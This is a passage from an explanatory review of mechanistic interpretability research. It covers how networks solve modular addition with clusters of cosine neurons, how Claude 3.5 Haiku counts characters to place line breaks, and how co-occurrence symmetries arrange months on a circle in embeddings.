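The correct answer leads the best wrong one by 0.11 with one cluster, 1.3 with two and 2.3 with three.

McCracken and colleagues estimate how many clusters a network needs if its frequencies are random. For modulus $n$, about $\ln n$ clusters give an even chance that the correct answer outscores every wrong one by at least 15 per cent of the correct answer's score. That is 4.5 clusters for modulus 91, which agrees with the number they found in trained networks. The derivation involves some rough approximations, but in experiments with moduli up to several thousand, the measured number of frequencies grows roughly as the logarithm of the modulus.

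### Earlier accounts, and an attempt to unite them

Researchers had previously described networks for modular addition in ways that seemed incompatible. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer placed the numbers on circles and added their angles, a mechanism later named the *Clock*. Zhong and colleagues then found networks that instead averaged the two points on the circle, a mechanism they named the *Pizza*, and networks that contained both mechanisms. Gromov constructed a solution that used every possible frequency, whereas the transformers had used only a handful. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks trained to combine the elements of any group do so by multiplying matrices that represent them. But Stander and colleagues found that networks trained under the same conditions to combine permutations used a mechanism based on *cosets*, which for ordinary numbers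 are sets whose members leave the same remainder when divided by a given number.

McCracken and colleagues argue that all of these are versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, remainders for moduli with no common factor determine a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each cluster in a network gives more weight to a set of answers, and the sets overlap at the correct one. The sets are only approximate cosets. The frequency-5 neuron responds most to 0, then to 8 and 5, which are one step of 8 away, and then to 3 and 10, which are two steps away.

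To test the account, McCracken and colleagues trained fully connected networks and both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers and ten random seeds for each combination of training settings. When they replaced the neurons with fitted cosines, the networks still got every answer right over a wide range of settings. After relabelling, neurons from the Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues published looked like those from a fully connected network. In the later layers of deep transformers, the fit needed terms that depend on $a+b$ as well as single cosines of $a$ and $b$.

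This is good evidence that most first-layer neurons are transformed copies of one function. The claim about approximate cosets adds less, because a cosine is positive over half of its cycle, so any neuron with a cosine response would qualify. The Clock and Pizza algorithms also differ in how they combine the two inputs. McCracken and colleagues accept that their algorithm is a template that leaves such details open, and they only conjecture that it extends to other groups.

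#### Uneven phases and other exceptions

The derivation above assumed one neuron for every pair of phases, but real clusters are much smaller. In one example with modulus 91, a cluster of 14 neurons with frequency 21 had phases spread evenly over a grid. McCracken and colleagues saw such an even spread only about half the time. In other cases the phases looked random, and they don't know why. If the phases are spread unevenly, some terms no longer cancel, and the cluster's output depends on $a$ and $b$ separately as well as on their sum. The neurons can still be perfect copies, and other clusters can outweigh the error.

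About a quarter of the training runs on modulus 91 also produced neurons that combine several frequencies and that no relabelling can turn into a single cosine. In one network, removing a whole cluster of these neurons hardly affected accuracy. Narrow networks had more neurons with a weak second frequency than wide ones.

A typical network lacks most of the copies that the group would allow. For modulus 91, it uses four or five of the 45 possible frequencies. A network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding (a list of numbers that stands for each input) uses all of them. Adding such an embedding or a second layer reduces them to a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. Over 100,000 training runs, though, every frequency occurred about equally often, so the symmetry missing from each network seems to hold for the population of networks.

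### How a language model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, is the most detailed study of a family in a language model. It examines how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text of fixed width. The model receives *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, without their lengths in characters. To place a line break, it has to count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and calculate whether the next word still fits.

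Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks and wrapped it again at 28 widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then averaged the activation of each feature in a large learned dictionary at every character count. Ten features had smooth, hill-shaped tuning curves. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features were active at once. The researchers compare these features to curve detectors and to *place cells*, neurons in the brain that fire when an animal is at a particular location.

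The ten features are samples from a continuous curve. The researchers averaged the model's activations separately for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation between the averages, which lay along a twisting curve in that six-dimensional space. Reconstructing the activations from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks.

To check that the model uses this curve, the researchers changed the character count it represented for a line with 42 characters. They subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they altered only the six dimensions. Deleting those dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens.

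#### Comparing a count with a shifted width

The model represents the line width on a second, similar curve. *Attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens, compare the two. A head applies one matrix to the current token's activations and another to each earlier token's, and takes information mainly from the tokens where the two results match.

A simplified version with one circle shows how this can detect the end of a line. Let the count $i$ be the point $(\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$ and the width $k$ the point $(\cos\omega k, \sin\omega k)$. If the head's matrices turn the first point by $\omega\varepsilon$, the match between the two is

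$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\big).$$

The score is highest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line's width. This is the same kind of calculation as in modular addition, where the score depends only on $k-a-b$. If the model stored the count as a single number, a linear map could only rescale or move it, and the product of count and width would not peak at a particular difference.

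Gurnee and colleagues found several such heads in one layer, each aligning the curves at a different offset. One head's output was similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of three heads' outputs was distinct for each value. Later in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary through the averages for the two quantities then separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, the same boundary ranked a token that precedes a line break above one that doesn't in 91 per cent of pairs.

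Once we understand the curve and the shift, we can explain the heads together instead of tracing every connection between the count features and the width features. The researchers call the extra work that separate features require a "complexity tax". But they needed the features to get started. Their first attempt, without features, failed because they did not yet know that the model represents the character count and the line width separately.

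#### Where the copies differ

The tuning curves become wider at larger counts, so shifting a feature by ten characters doesn't give an exact copy. If the width grew in proportion to the count, the right transformation would be a change of scale, and the curves would be shifted copies of one another when plotted against the logarithm of the count. The curve also deviates somewhat from the pure waves of the simplified example, which explain up to 10 per cent less of the variance than the best set of the same number of dimensions.

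Averaging over a family of features can hide differences between them. Three features covered about the same range, 20 to 45 characters, but one was active for all line widths, one was more active for wide lines, and one responded mainly when the end of the line was near. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to the characters @@, which mark positions in records of changes to computer code. Inserting @@ into ordinary prose disrupted the prediction of a line break, while most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

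### Months on a circle

Language models also arrange the months on a circle, and recent work traces the circle to the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words $x$ and $y$ occur near each other:

$$M_{xy} = \frac{P_{xy} - P_xP_y}{\tfrac12\,(P_{xy} + P_xP_y)}.$$

$P_{xy}$ is the probability that the words occur together, and $P_x$ and $P_y$ are their separate probabilities. $M_{xy}$ is zero if the words are independent and 0.67 if they occur together twice as often as expected by chance. Simple word-embedding models, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, approximately learn the strongest patterns in this table.

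For months, $M_{xy}$ depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and February have about the same value as November and December. The table of months has the same structure as the weights between evenly spaced curve detectors, and its patterns are waves. The strongest wave completes one cycle a year, so month $m$ lies near $(\cos 2\pi m/12,\ \sin 2\pi m/12)$. Weaker waves, with two or more cycles a year, occupy further dimensions. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve. The predicted shapes also match the activations of large language models, although the proofs cover only word embeddings.

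Karkada and colleagues then removed all direct co-occurrences between months from the table, and the circle remained. The use of many other words also depends on the season. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "two" were not.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory from intervals to any group. Their condition is $M_{gx,\,gy} = M_{xy}$ for every transformation $g$, so moving both words together leaves their association unchanged. They tested it in three cases:

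| Words | Transformations | Similarity to the predicted geometry | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months in Wikipedia text | Steps around the year | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 24 chords in Bach's chorales | Transposing and inverting | 0.98 | Not given |
| Stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2 | Rotating the sky | 0.92 | 0.12 |

For chords, Storan and colleagues also replaced each association with the average over all pairs that the group treats as equivalent. The averages explained 82 per cent of the variation in the original table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings came close to that figure. The evidence for stars in text is weaker. The four astronomy books gave a similarity of only 0.55, and Storan and colleagues had selected them from 24 because the word statistics in these four already followed positions in the sky. A much larger sample of Wikipedia showed no such relation.

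The theory explains why the directions for different months are related by a rotation and so form a circle. For the units to be a family of copies, some would also have to respond to sentences about March exactly as others respond to matching sentences about February. The circle also doesn't show how a model calculates with months. According to the title of a paper by Feucht and colleagues (2026), which Karkada and colleagues cite, the language model Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

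### Finding a transformation for text

We can rotate a photograph without knowing what it shows, but no comparable operation exists for sentences. If we move every month forward by one, "The shop closes in July" becomes an equally ordinary sentence about August, but "Christmas is in December" becomes false. The word "may" is also usually a verb rather than a month. The formula $f_g(x) = f(g^{-1}x)$ can therefore hold only for a chosen set of sentences. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many words belong to no set with a suitable symmetry. A feature for sarcasm, for example, has no obvious partner to test.

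*Controlled substitutions* are the closest equivalent to the rotation test. We can write sentences in which only the month changes, predict which feature should respond to each version, and compare the responses across many sentences, including some that barely activate either feature. Similarly, we can re-wrap the same prose so that only the line width changes. In both cases, the result applies only to the kind of text tested.

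Shifts of position apply to more text, since every token has a place in its line or document. But a position can't be shifted back past the start of a line, and the copies need not be exact even in the middle, because the tuning curves widen.

With a *learned linear map*, like those that researchers fitted to rotated images, we don't have to specify the change in the activations by hand. For example, we could look for a matrix that maps the average activation for each month to that for the next. A good fit would prove very little, though, because large models have thousands of dimensions, and if the twelve averages are linearly independent, some matrix will map them to one another perfectly in any order, including a random one. A safer test would restrict the map to a few dimensions, check it on months left out of the fit, and repeat the procedure with shuffled months. Character counts allow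 a stricter test because a map within their six-dimensional space has only 36 coefficients and would have to move 149 points to their neighbours. However, these points are not independent, because they lie on a smooth curve.

### Families and similar neurons in different models

Members of a family belong to one model and respond alike after we transform the input. Researchers also look for *universality*, meaning that separately trained models develop similar units, circuits or algorithms. For example, two image networks may both have a detector for the same curve at the same angle. Universality lets us reuse an explanation in another model, but it doesn't reduce the number of units we have to explain in the first one.

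In modular addition, a test for universality that correlates two models' unit responses to the same inputs can miss a match completely. Two networks may learn entirely different frequencies, and cosines of different frequencies have a correlation of exactly zero over all inputs. Yet if the modulus is prime, relabelling the inputs makes the neurons identical. A search across models therefore also has to allow for transformations, or different members of the same family will look unrelated.

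For character counting, Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes gave features with very similar tuning curves. Since all the dictionaries describe the same model, this is evidence that the features are stable, but little evidence that they are universal. Other studies suggest that counting curves recur across models. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* found one in a small transformer trained to break lines at a fixed width. The curve emerged at about the time the predictions became accurate, and deleting the corresponding dimensions earlier in training had no effect.

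*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same line-wrapping set-up to openly available language models and found features with similar hill-shaped tuning. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting, so a search for families that relied on the descriptions would probably overlook them. Plotting each feature's activation against the character count makes them easy to see.
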